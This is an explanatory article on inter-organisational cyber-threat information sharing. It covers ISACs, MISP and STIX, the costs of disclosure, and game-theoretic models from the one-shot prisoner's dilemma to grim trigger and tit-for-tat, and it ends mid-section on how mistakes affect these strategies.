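# Cyber-threat information sharing between organisations as a repeated game

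## Sharing information about cyberattacks, and the games used to study it

Cyber-threat information sharing is the exchange between organisations of what they know about attacks on computer systems. This *threat information* includes the internet addresses that attackers use, samples of their malicious software (malware), their methods, and the breaches an organisation has suffered. In *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) point out that companies in one industry often face attackers who use the same methods against the same kinds of system. What one company learns is therefore useful to the rest, and the aim of sharing is that when one organisation detects an attack, others can prevent similar ones.

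A firm that reports an attack uses its own staff's time and may have to admit a weakness, while much of the benefit goes to firms that the attackers have not reached yet. Each firm can therefore be tempted to use what others share while withholding its own information, which economists call *free-riding*. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices, where each party's result also depends on what the others choose.

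### One phishing wave, from the first firm to the others

One of several scenarios described by Johnson and colleagues illustrates most of what sharing involves. A criminal group uses a conference's public attendee list to find people in corporate accounting teams, who may have the authority to make payments. It sends them phishing emails, which trick the reader into opening a malicious file or giving away a password. The group wants control of machines and accounts so that it can transfer money abroad. One company spots the emails, and its investigators notice that every recipient attended the conference six months earlier. They contact the organisers and the other organisations that attended. On a conference call, the companies exchange the email headers, attachments and web addresses from the messages, and each then searches its own mail and network logs for matches. They agree to keep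 in touch through an informal email list.

Most of what they share on that call is *indicators*, technical traces which suggest that an attack is coming, is under way or has already succeeded. Examples include the address of a server that controls the malware, the subject line of the email, and a *file hash*, which is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents so that anyone who holds the hash can recognise the same file elsewhere. A firm can load indicators into a mail filter or firewall with little thought, but a person has to read about the attackers' *methods* and decide what to change. Here the method is to work from a conference list to accounting staff and from there to payments. Firms can also share breach details, meaning which attacks succeeded, which failed, and what defences the firm had in place at the time. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Using Private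 and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, list all of these, along with effective ways of preventing breaches, as information that a sharing agreement may ask its members to provide.

Organisations can share threat information between machines in a common language, STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)*, from the standards body OASIS, presents a STIX report as a graph. In its example, a campaign of attacks on banks is linked to the group behind it, the group to its malware, and the malware to the internet domain it contacts; an indicator describes how to recognise the malware on a machine. A companion protocol, TAXII, carries such reports from one system to another. OASIS (2021) approved the current 2.1 versions of both in June 2021, building on specifications from the US Department of Homeland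 Security. A shared format like this lets a recipient's defences begin blocking within seconds, whereas copying the information by hand might take hours or days.

A firm also needs a channel for sharing its report. One is an *Information Sharing and Analysis Center* (ISAC), through which organisations in the same sector exchange threat information. Members of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, share through interest groups and a platform called Intelligence Exchange. Another channel is MISP, free open-source software that any group of organisations can run for itself. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018), written by MISP's developers, describes a network of equals in which every participant can both produce and consume information. The firm that enters an item chooses who receives it: only the firm itself, everyone on the same server, directly connected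 servers, a named group of partners, or everyone. A private-sector MISP community run by the developers began in 2012 with users who knew each other and had grown to 1,646 users from 845 organisations by January 2018.

These routes overlap. For example, RH-ISAC, the centre for retail and hospitality companies, runs a MISP server for its core members. Organisations also share a lot of information without a centre or MISP, by telephone or on private email lists like the one in the phishing scenario. The UK Government's *Cyber-threat intelligence information sharing guide* (2021) notes that a mailing list is easier to access than a web portal but generally less secure.

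MISP also carries feedback on shared indicators. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (Mokaddem, Wagener et al., 2019) describes "sightings", which are reports from a person or a detection system that an indicator has been seen or was a false alarm. The same network can carry the numbers of bank accounts that criminals use to move stolen money. Some accounting systems load these numbers automatically and warn an accountant who is about to pay into one of the accounts.

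### How soon the information goes stale

Organisations have little time to warn each other about phishing. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, monitored visits to phishing pages for a year and found that the average large-scale campaign took 21 hours from its start to its last victim. A targeted wave may be shorter or longer, but a company that needs two days to approve a message would send it after the average campaign had ended. According to the UK guide, however, information may be inaccurate if shared too soon and may have lost its value if shared too late.

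How long an item stays useful depends on its kind. The Pyramid of Pain, devised by the security researcher David Bianco, ranks clues by how much trouble blocking them causes attackers. According to *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), an attacker can get round a block on a file hash in under an hour by recompiling the program, and a block on an internet address in a day or two by renting another server. Redesigning the whole method of attack can take months.

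An indicator can lose its value in two ways. A file hash usually stays correct, because the file is still malicious, but it becomes less useful once the attacker moves on to another file. An IP address can become wrong, because the internet provider may assign it to an innocent customer after the attacker gives it up, and firms that still block the address will then block that customer. Iklody and colleagues therefore propose a score for each indicator that falls to zero by a set date and returns to its starting value whenever somebody sights the indicator again. With one setting of their formula and a life of seven days, an address that starts at 80 falls to 60 after three and a half days and to about 21 after six. The score falls slowly at first by design, because the attackers are probably still active in the first hours. Sharing an address also makes it lose its value faster, because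 attackers have more reason to abandon it as more members block it.

### Where ISACs came from

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) go back to a US presidential directive of May 1998 on protecting critical infrastructure, the systems such as power, banking and telecommunications on which the economy and government depend. In its white paper on the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of these systems to create such a centre. Companies were to design it themselves, with government help. It could be modelled on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, in which case it would have no regulatory or police role. The white paper refers to a single centre, but separate ones were formed for each sector. The first opened in 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs, a coordinating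 body that now has 28 member organisations.

The white paper also stated a preference for voluntary participation, with regulation only where the market had materially failed. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) found that joining and reporting were voluntary in all the American sharing organisations of this type that they considered. The United States and the European Union had breach-reporting laws, but most required firms to report to an authority, not to other firms.

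### What sharing costs

In another scenario by Johnson and colleagues, criminals steal millions of card numbers from a large retailer. The retailer notifies its customers but does not disclose how the attack worked, and within weeks attackers use the same methods to breach several other retailers.

An organisation that shares information about an attack has to document the incident, often in terminology the sharing group prescribes, and remove anything that should not leave the organisation. Naghizadeh and Liu count the hours this takes among the costs of disclosure. Johnson and colleagues add tools, infrastructure and training, and they expect organisations that actively produce information to spend more on communication than others do.

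A report can also put the firm that makes it at risk. Security logs and scan results may reveal what its defences can detect, and an attacker who learns this can change approach or pick another way in. Customers and investors may also react badly. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies, from 2003 and 2004, in which companies lost market value after publicly announcing a breach. A confidential report to a few peers should do less harm if it stays confidential, so the firm has to judge how likely it is to leak.

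Sharing threat information carries legal risk. The information may contain personal data, such as the names and addresses in a batch of phishing emails, and a careless disclosure can break the law or a contract, lead to a lawsuit or disrupt a police investigation. Company lawyers may therefore restrict what the security team sends, and their review takes hours, during which the indicators are ageing. These concerns date back to the beginning of the ISACs, when the 1998 white paper ordered studies of companies' liability for sharing information and the legal obstacles to doing so.

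Finally, the other members of a sector's ISAC are often competitors. A rival can use what it learns from a firm to win over that firm's customers. Naghizadeh and Liu add that a firm that knows how to stop a current attack might gain by saying nothing, because if the attack hits a rival, some of the rival's customers may change supplier.

However, a firm can benefit directly from sharing. Johnson and colleagues describe a company that posts a malware sample in its sector's forum and receives an analysis from a member with better specialists. MISP shows contributors whether other organisations have met the same threat, which Iklody and colleagues regard as a strong incentive to share. Sharing therefore goes against a firm's interest only when the costs exceed what the firm gets back from its own sharing, as Naghizadeh and Liu assume they do.

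### Players, payoffs and repetition

The vocabulary of game theory is easiest to learn from a small example. Ana and Ben are neighbours who each own a dog and work on different days. Every week each of them decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to walk the other's dog. Helping takes one hour and saves the dog's owner three hours, because the owner no longer has to drive home in the middle of the day.

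Ana and Ben are the *players*. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Here it is the hours saved minus the hours spent. If both help, each gets a payoff of 2. If neither helps, each gets 0. If only Ben helps, Ana gets 3 and Ben gets −1.

Suppose Ana considers only this week. If Ben helps, she gets 3 by staying at home and 2 by helping. If Ben stays at home, she gets 0 by staying at home too and −1 by helping. Staying at home is better for her whatever Ben does, which makes it a *dominant strategy*. The same is true for Ben, so both stay at home and neither walks the other's dog. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. Both neighbours would prefer that they both help, but each could then gain an hour by dropping out.

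A game with this structure is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The name comes from a story about two suspects questioned separately by the police. Each does better by informing on the other, yet both would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed.

Ana and Ben, however, will face the same choice next week. In a *repeated game*, the same players play one game again and again. The game they play in a single period (here, one week) is the *stage game*. Each player can now base this week's choice on what happened before. For example, Ana might help this week but stop helping if Ben does not help her. A strategy therefore specifies what a player will do after every possible history. Staying at home still gains Ben an hour this week, but he may lose Ana's help later.

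The weight of that later loss depends on *discounting*. An hour saved next month is worth less to Ben than an hour saved today, partly because he would rather have it sooner and partly because one of them may have moved away by then. The *discount factor*, written δ, combines both reasons into one number between 0 and 1, the weight a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Suppose Ben values an hour next week at 0.95 of an hour now, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the arrangement survives the week. Then δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Two hours saved next week count as about 1.7 hours today, and two hours saved the week after as about 1.5. Game theorists describe a player with δ near 1 as patient, but δ also depends on how likely the arrangement is to last, so even a calm person has a low δ if they are about to move away. Discounting is separate from the ageing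 of indicators, in which an old address loses its value to a firm that wants to block an attack.

In threat sharing, the players are firms that choose in each period whether to *share* or *withhold* what they have learned about attacks. Naghizadeh and Liu model the members of an ISAC this way, holding each firm's security spending fixed and looking only at whether it discloses fully and honestly. A firm benefits when others share but is harmed by sharing its own information, so in any single period it does better by withholding. Detecting withholding is harder for firms than for the neighbours, because Ben can tell whether somebody walked his dog, but a bank that hears nothing from another bank cannot easily tell whether there was anything to report.

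Johnson and colleagues observe that many organisations only consume indicators, while some, often those with more advanced security teams, also publish their own. What would make a firm share its indicators if it benefits today from withholding them?

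## Why a single exchange ends in withholding

In a single exchange, a firm may have no reason to share what it knows. Suppose two banks that will never deal with each other again have each learned something about current attacks. Each decides whether to pass it on without knowing what the other will choose. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Inter-Temporal Incentives in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, describe this stage game with two numbers: G, a firm's gain when the other shares, and L, its loss when it shares its own information. A firm that sends only half of what it knows counts as withholding.

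The table below uses G = 10 and L = 4. The units are arbitrary, and neither number comes from a measurement.

| | Firm 2 shares | Firm 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares | Each gets G − L = 6 | Firm 1 gets −L = −4, firm 2 gets G = 10 |
| Firm 1 withholds | Firm 1 gets G = 10, firm 2 gets −L = −4 | Each gets 0 |

Firm 1 can choose its best action without knowing what firm 2 will do. If firm 2 shares, firm 1 gets 6 by sharing and 10 by withholding. If firm 2 withholds, firm 1 gets −4 by sharing and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 4 in both cases because firm 1 avoids the cost L, so it is a dominant strategy. The same holds for firm 2, so both firms withhold and get 0, although each would get 6 if both shared.

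Firm 1 does better by withholding, however confident it is that firm 2 will share. If it believes firm 2 will share with probability p, it expects 10p − 4 from sharing and 10p from withholding. Sharing therefore lowers its expected payoff by 4 at every value of p, even when it is certain that firm 2 will share (p = 1).

### What the argument assumes

The reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Sharing costs the firm that shares (L is above zero).
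2. The gain goes to the other firm, whether or not that firm shares in return.
3. The gain is larger than the cost (G is above L).
4. Neither firm can commit itself in advance to sharing.

The cost of sharing varies widely. Hausken (2017), in *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers*, remarks that it may cost practically nothing beyond providing the information, which seems about right for a list of addresses that one machine sends to another. Sharing a confidential report can cost much more if the report leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, describe a case from January 2003 in which Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government, of passing on the vulnerabilities the company had reported. The company believed that potential competitors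 had received them, and it broke off relations with CERT.

The premise that the gain goes to the other firm leaves out any benefit to the sharer. In their longer paper, *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, Naghizadeh and Liu allow for such a benefit, since partners and customers may trust a firm more if it is open about its security. They assume that this benefit is smaller than the cost of sharing, mainly because sharing harms the firm's reputation and market position. The evidence they cite for that harm concerns public announcements, not confidential reports. Much of the disagreement between the economic models below is about this assumption.

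A withholding firm might also lose access to what the others share. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) analyses competitors that pool information about their market, not about attacks. A firm that stays out keeps its own information secret but cannot see the pooled data. With enough members, this loss can outweigh the benefit of secrecy, so sharing can be an equilibrium even in a single round. A threat-sharing group would find it hard to exclude withholding firms in this way, because an urgent warning has to go out before anyone knows which recipients will send one back.

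If G were below L, withholding would still be dominant, but both firms would also be better off withholding than sharing. For example, if G were 3 and L were 4, two firms that both shared would each end with −1. This can happen when the partner already has the information, since a second copy of a malicious address is no use to it.

An enforceable contract would solve the problem. If the two banks agree to a penalty of 5 for withholding, a bank that withholds while the other shares gets 10 − 5 = 5, which is less than the 6 it would get by sharing. Any penalty above L has this effect. But somebody has to prove that the bank knew something it did not report, and Naghizadeh and Liu regard monitoring as inevitably imperfect, because the information is private and others cannot verify it. Taking turns does not help either. If one bank sends its report first, the other already has its 10 and would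 lose 4 by replying. The first bank can foresee this, so it withholds its report.

### What counts as free-riding

A firm *free-rides* when it uses threat information that others share while withholding information of its own that they could use. In the table, the free-rider gets 10. When both firms withhold, neither free-rides, because neither receives any information from the other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, free-riding may discourage other firms from sharing.

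A firm may report nothing because it was not attacked or did not notice the attack. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, cite a 2002 survey that asked companies whom they notify after a security incident. About 48 per cent said no one, and fewer than 10 per cent said an ISAC. A lack of attacks cannot explain these answers, since the question was about what companies do after an incident. The answers do not establish free-riding, though, because a company that notifies no one may not be using other companies' information either.

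*Underinvestment* in security is different from free-riding. A firm may share everything it finds but spend too little on detecting attacks because it expects others to warn it. A rule that forced every firm to share would end free-riding but not underinvestment.

A firm may also withhold because it wants a rival to suffer a breach. If preparing and sending a report cost nothing, a free-rider would have no reason to withhold, but a firm that expects to win customers worth 3 when its rival is breached still would. Naghizadeh and Liu include these lost customers in L, so their table covers both motives. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this motive would give firms some reason to withhold, but they exclude it so that they can examine less obvious obstacles. They do this by assuming that neither firm's profits depend on whether the other suffers a breach.

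### Shared information in place of a firm's own spending

Game-theoretic models dominate the research on this subject, according to *Information Sharing in Cybersecurity*, a review of 82 papers. Later models often start from the one by Gordon and colleagues, in which disclosure has no direct cost, such as staff time or harm to reputation. Each of two firms protects one set of data, such as customer records, and decides how much to spend on security. If a firm shares, a portion of its spending also protects its partner. In the simplest version, the protection a firm receives is a perfect substitute for its own spending, so it spends one dollar less for every dollar's worth it receives.

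An example shows why firms still withhold. Suppose each firm would spend 12 if it were alone, and each now shares half of what it learns. Each then spends 8, receives the equivalent of 4 from the other, and is as safe as it would be alone for two-thirds of the price. If firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 receives nothing and goes back to spending 12. Half of that, worth 6, reaches firm 1, which needs to spend only 6 itself. Firm 1 saves 2 by withholding, because firm 2 spends more to replace the lost help and still shares half of what it learns.

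Gordon and colleagues find that a firm's costs rise with the portion of information it shares, and they conclude that no sharing is the only equilibrium. But the incentive to withhold is weaker in their model than in the payoff table. If firm 2 shares nothing, firm 1 spends 12 whether or not it shares, whereas in the table it would lose 4 by sharing. Strictly speaking, an outcome in which only one firm shares is therefore also an equilibrium of their model.

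In the model, firms would underinvest even without withholding. If an ISAC could make both firms share, each would still choose its spending based only on its own losses, so a small increase by either would benefit the two together by more than it cost.

Enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total costs in this model but does not always make the firm safer. In one example, a firm cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when it begins to receive information, and its probability of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm accepts the extra risk because the saving exceeds the increase in its expected losses. Naghizadeh and Liu hold security spending fixed in their own model partly to exclude this effect, since a firm has one more reason to withhold information if its partner cuts spending.

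How well the model fits depends on what firms share. A list of malicious addresses can replace some of the work of finding them. But a firm that has cut its security team too far cannot do much with a description of how a new group of attackers operates, so spending and sharing probably go together for that kind of information.

### Customers who reward sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two competitors first choose how much to invest in security and what portion of their security information to share, from 0 to 1, and then set their prices. When firm 2 shares, customers have more confidence in firm 1's security, and firm 1's demand rises. The size of this effect is the *demand spillover*, d. Firm 2 risks losing its own customers if the information it shares leaks.

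Sharing benefits the rival at the sharing firm's expense, but it also affects prices. When the rival faces stronger demand, it raises its prices, which lets the sharing firm raise its own. The sharing firm therefore gets part of the benefit back through weaker price competition.

A simplified case shows how much sharing this can support. Let the cost of leaks be k times the square of the portion a firm shares. Let t be each firm's investment in security, and let r measure how easily customers can replace one firm's product with the other's, from 0 (not at all) to almost 1 (nearly identical products). The equilibrium condition of Gal-Or and Ghose then reduces to

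s = r × d × t / 4k,

where s is the portion that each firm shares. With r = 0.8, d = 0.5, t = 2 and k = 0.5, each firm shares 40 per cent of its information. If r falls to 0.4 and investment stays the same, each shares 20 per cent. Closer competitors share more, which is the opposite of what one might expect, because they have more to gain from weakening price competition. If d is zero, they share nothing.

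In the full model, sharing and investment are usually *strategic complements*, meaning that when one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both. Firms share some information without outside pressure, but never all of it, and less than would be best for society. If the cost of security grows with a firm's sales, the information it shares lowers its rival's cost per sale, which lets the rival charge less. When this effect is large enough, free-riding returns, and a firm responds to more sharing by its rival by sharing less itself.

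All of this depends on customers noticing that a firm shares information. Gal-Or and Ghose give the example of security vendors such as Symantec, whose large corporate customers may well care whether a supplier belongs to the technology sector's ISAC. A retail bank's customers would be unlikely to know that it had reported a phishing wave to other banks in confidence. For such a firm, d is probably close to zero, and the model then gives the same result as the payoff table.

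### Firms exposed to each other's breaches

A firm may have a more direct reason to help others if their breaches can spread to it. An attacker who breaks into a supplier, for example, may use the supplier's connection to a customer to enter the customer's network. Hausken (2007), in *Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks*, calls this *interdependence* and finds that both sharing and security investment increase with it. Both also increase with the size of the attack up to a point, then decline. Yet firms that decide individually still free-ride in this model.

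Hausken's 2017 model has two firms and two hackers. The firms can share information with each other, and so can the hackers. A fixed proportion of any attack on one firm carries over to the other, and the same proportion of each firm's defence protects the other. Firms share more when the information is more useful to the recipient and when other forms of defence are expensive, and they share less when leaks cost more.

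The amount of sharing this model predicts should be read with some caution. In the set-up, a firm's sharing strengthens its partner's defence, but in the solution Hausken counts it as part of the firm's own defence. The predicted amount therefore does not depend on how interdependent the firms are, and it is above zero even for two unconnected firms, which in the set-up have little reason to share.

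The results also depend on the formula used for the probability of a breach. When Gao, Zhong and Mei (2013) replaced Hausken's 2007 formula with another common one in *Security investment and information sharing under an alternative security breach probability function*, some of the well-known results changed drastically. The models also differ on how sharing and investment interact. Hausken found that they replace each other, while Gal-Or and Ghose found that they reinforce each other. *Information Security Strategies for Information-Sharing Firms Considering a Strategic Hacker* suggests that sharing security knowledge and investing in security replace each other when two firms exchange little business information, and reinforce each other when they exchange a lot. In all the models, firms left to themselves fall short of what would be best for them collectively.

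### When the game is not a prisoner's dilemma

A firm can also benefit from its own sharing, for example through better prices or a safer partner. Let B be the total of these benefits, which we assume does not depend on what the other firm does. A firm then gets G − L + B if both share, B − L if it shares alone, G if only the other shares, and 0 if neither does. Switching from withholding to sharing therefore changes its payoff by B − L, whether or not the other firm shares.

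Withholding is therefore dominant only if L − B, the net cost of sharing, is above zero. Both firms are better off sharing than withholding only if L − B is below G. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when L − B lies between 0 and G. With G = 10, this gives:

| L | B | L − B | Each gets if both share | A firm gets if it shares alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −4 | Dilemma: both withhold |
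| 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 | −1 | Dilemma: both withhold |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | 11 | 1 | Both share unprompted |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | −2 | −12 | Both withhold, and are better off for it |

An automated feed that sends file hashes and addresses with hardly any labour might have an L of 0.1. The dilemma formally remains, since 0.1 is between 0 and 10, but a very small return is enough to end it. MISP provides one such return by showing contributors that other organisations have met the same threat. Automation lowers L much less for breach details, which a person has to write up and a lawyer may have to read. The dilemma is therefore sharpest for knowledge of attackers' methods, the information that stays useful longest. Automation also does not solve the problem in Gordon and colleagues' model, where firms withhold even though disclosure is free.

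For connected firms, B is a fraction of what the partner gains. In the model of Gao and colleagues, the information a firm shares strengthens its partner's defence, and part of that added strength also protects the firm. If the partner gains 10 and 30 per cent of that gain also protects the firm, B is 3, which is less than L = 4, so the dilemma persists. Above 40 per cent, B exceeds L and the firm shares out of self-interest.

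However, one organisation often depends on another that does not depend on it. *Shall we collaborate?* (Garrido-Pelaz, González-Manzano and Pastrana, 2016) simulates networks in which damage spreads from an attacked organisation to those that rely on its services, even if the dependent organisations know how to stop the same attack. For example, a chain of shops may rely on a payment processor that does not rely on the shops. If half of the processor's gain of 10 comes back to the chain, the chain receives 5 for a cost of 4, so it shares whatever the processor does. The processor gets nothing back from its own sharing, so it withholds. The chain ends with 1 and the processor with 10.

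Two firms depend on each other most when an attacker needs data from both. Liu, Ji and Mookerjee call such data complementary in a paper whose abstract Schneier (2011) reprints in *Sharing Security Information and the Prisoner's Dilemma*. UT Dallas (2021) explains in a summary of the research that a hacker has to steal both sets and combine them before selling them. Each firm then protects its own data by helping the other, and the two share without outside pressure, although they still invest too little. If either firm's data is enough for the hacker, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma.

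Some threat information is useful only in combination. Suppose one bank holds the phishing emails from a fraud and another holds the numbers of the accounts that received the money, and only the two together identify the criminals. This may resemble a *stag hunt*, a game named after a story by Rousseau, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. In the formal definition in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016), the payoff from hunting deer rises with the number of hunters who do so, while the payoff from hunting hare is constant. There are two equilibria, one in which everyone hunts deer and one in which nobody does.

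The need to combine information does not by itself make threat sharing a stag hunt. If the first bank sends its emails to the second, the second holds both halves and can identify the criminals without sending anything back. It still gets 10, and the game is the original dilemma. The game becomes a stag hunt if the banks instead send their halves to an ISAC, which analyses them and gives both banks the result. A bank that withholds then gets 0 whatever the other does, because the ISAC has nothing to combine. A bank that shares gets 6 if the other shares too and −4 if the other withholds.

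Free-riding is impossible in this version, and a bank's choice now depends on how likely it thinks its partner is to share. A bank that expects the other to share with probability p gets 10p − 4 on average by sharing and 0 by withholding, so it shares if p is above 0.4. Two banks that each put the chance at 0.3 would both withhold, even though each would share if it were sure the other would too.

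## Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and more forgiving sharing policies

Two banks that expect to deal with each other again can each make future sharing depend on whether the other shares now. Each follows a policy, or strategy, and a bank considering withholding has to take into account how its partner will respond under that partner's policy. The stage game is again the dilemma with G = 10 and L = 4. At the end of each period, each bank sees exactly whether the other shared. Real firms can often hide what they withhold, which makes every result in this section harder to achieve.

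### Why a known last period ends sharing

Suppose the two banks agree to exchange threat information for the four months before a large sporting event and then stop. In month four there is no later sharing to lose, so each bank faces the single exchange again and withholds. In month three, both know that month four will end in withholding whatever they do now, so sharing earns nothing later and both withhold. The same argument applies to month two and then to month one, so they never share at all. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. It applies equally to forty months, provided that both banks know which month is the last and expect each other to reason this way.

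An announced merger can have the same effect. Suppose a bank learns in January that its partner's new owner will end the exchange in June. Neither bank then has a reason to share in the last round, since no later sharing depends on it. If both expect that, they also have no reason to share in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round back to January.

Backward induction cannot start in an open-ended relationship because the firms don't know which month will be the last. Even if the relationship is certain to end some day, as long as another month might follow, a firm that withholds information today risks losing what its partners would have shared later.

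Sharing can also survive a fixed end date if the last stage is a different game with more than one equilibrium. Naghizadeh and Liu consider two firms that first decide whether to share and then enter a business partnership, which can be very profitable or only slightly so. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the firms can reserve the better one for a partner that shared. If the good partnership is worth 8 to each firm and the poor one 2, and each firm sees exactly what the other did, withholding gains a firm 4 in the first stage and loses it 6 in the second. The firm therefore shares if its δ is at least two-thirds.

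### Grim trigger and the patience it requires

The harshest policy is *grim trigger*: share until the other firm withholds, then withhold for ever. If both firms follow it and neither withholds, each gets 6 in every period. With a discount factor of δ, this is worth

6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6 / (1 − δ).

A firm that withholds today gets 10 now and 0 in every later period, because its partner never shares again. Sharing is at least as good if

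6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 6 ≥ 10 − 10δ, and so δ ≥ 0.4. With letters in place of the numbers, (G − L) / (1 − δ) ≥ G, which simplifies to

δ ≥ L / G.

Waiting before withholding does not change the answer, because the firm faces the same comparison in every period.

A threat deters only if the other side believes the firm would carry it out. This threat is credible because, once both firms have begun to withhold, a firm that shared again would lose 4 and get nothing in return. Grim trigger is therefore a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which means that no firm can gain by departing from it after any history, including one in which a firm has already withheld.

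A threshold of 0.4 is low. A firm that discounts later payoffs only for the chance that the relationship ends will share even when each period has a 60 per cent chance of being the last. The threshold rises with the cost L, to 0.8 if L is 8. It falls if the firm gains a benefit B from its own sharing. The condition then becomes δ ≥ (L − B) / G, so a firm with L = 4 and B = 3 needs a δ of only 0.1.

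### What determines a real firm's δ

The model does not fix the length of a period. *Fair and Private Rewarding in a Coalitional Game of Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Vakilinia and Sengupta) gives a year as an example of a sharing cycle, while two banks that swap phishing indicators might measure periods in days. Here a period is best treated as the time between occasions when the firms have something worth sharing, so the frequency of incidents has a large effect on δ.

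If a firm gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.9 and its sharing arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year, its δ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when incidents come once a year. δ rises to about 0.98 when incidents come once a month. It falls to 0.81⁵, or about 0.35, when they come once in five years, and grim trigger can then no longer support sharing.

This makes sharing harder to sustain for breach details, because a firm has them to share much less often than malicious addresses and loses more by sharing them. With L = 8 and one breach every two years, the firm needs a δ of 0.8 but has one of about 0.66. Two firms can solve this by treating all their exchanges as one relationship, so that a firm which withholds a breach report also loses the monthly indicators. At a δ of 0.98, and with the payoffs of the running example, future monthly exchanges are worth roughly 300 to each firm,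 so withholding a breach report to avoid a loss of 8 would not be worth the risk.

Staff turnover lowers δ if the exchange depends on people who know each other. If two analysts run it and each has an 80 per cent chance of still being in the job next year, there is a 64 per cent chance that both will be. With the same weight of 0.9 on next year's payoff, δ for a yearly exchange is 0.58. A written agreement between the two firms, or a shared mailbox in place of two personal ones, would raise δ again.

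### What the folk theorem establishes

Grim trigger is one of many equilibria. According to the *folk theorem*, players who are patient enough and see each other's actions can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others can impose. In the sharing game that payoff is 0, because a firm can always secure 0 by withholding. Two patient firms can therefore sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both are above 0.

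These include some rather unfair ones. Firm 1 might share every month while firm 2 shares in two months out of three. Firm 1 then gets 6, 6 and −4, an average of about 2.7, and firm 2 gets 6, 6 and 10, an average of about 7.3. If the penalty for departing from this pattern is permanent withholding, a patient firm 1 will accept it, because 2.7 is better than the zero it would get each month once sharing stopped.

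Permanent withholding is also an equilibrium for any value of δ, because a firm can only lose by sharing with a partner that never shares. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that folk theorems show cooperation is possible but do not predict that it will occur. If δ is above 0.4, the members of an ISAC could therefore share, but which equilibrium they settle on depends largely on what they expect of each other.

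### Tit-for-tat and a threat that a patient firm would not carry out

Permanently expelling a partner over one missing report seems excessive. Under *tit-for-tat*, a firm shares in the first period and then copies what the other firm did in the previous period. In practice, this means matching contributions, so a firm sends a report this month only if it received one last month.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, each decision to share costs L now and brings a report worth G one period later. Sharing is worthwhile if

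δG ≥ L, or δ ≥ L / G.

This threshold, 0.4, is the same as for grim trigger. It applies whether the firm plans to withhold once or for ever, because each act of sharing has the same cost and the same later return.

Under tit-for-tat, a firm may be unwilling to punish. Suppose firm 2 withheld last period, so tit-for-tat requires firm 1 to withhold now. Doing so saves firm 1 the cost L, but firm 2, which also plays tit-for-tat, will then withhold next period, and firm 1 will lose a report worth δG today. Firm 1 is willing to punish only if L ≥ δG, which means δ ≤ L / G. It is willing to share in the first place only if δ ≥ L / G, so both conditions hold only when δ = L / G.

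The loss from punishing can be large. With δ = 0.9, a firm that keeps sharing after the offence can expect 6 per round, worth 60. If it retaliates, the two firms take turns withholding, and it gets 10, −4, 10, −4 and so on, worth about 34. A patient firm would therefore rather not retaliate, but if firm 2 foresees this, the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

Tit-for-tat nevertheless won a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which researchers submitted computer programs and every program played every other. Anatol Rapoport entered it, and it finished ahead of 13 other submissions. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, although everyone who entered knew the first result. It never outscored the program it was playing, since it never withheld first, but it built up a high total by cooperating with most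 of them. How well a policy does depends on the policies it meets. Axelrod worked out that a program that retaliated only after its opponent withheld twice in a row would have won the first tournament, but when somebody entered it in the second, it came 24th because other programs exploited it.

### What mistakes do to both policies

A firm may intend to share but fail because the analyst who writes the reports is ill, the automatic feed breaks, or the lawyers have not finished reviewing a document by the end of the month. It may also share when it meant to withhold, for instance because nobody switched off the feed to a suspended partner. Suppose that in each period each firm has a 5 per cent chance of doing the opposite of what it intends. Its partner sees exactly what it did, but not what it intended.

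Under grim trigger, one accidental failure to share ends sharing permanently. Both firms share as intended with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so sharing has almost a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in each period and lasts about ten periods on average. At δ = 0.9 the relationship is worth about 32 to each firm, compared with 60 if neither ever made a mistake. Because firms have less to lose, they must be more patient to share at all, and the minimum δ rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

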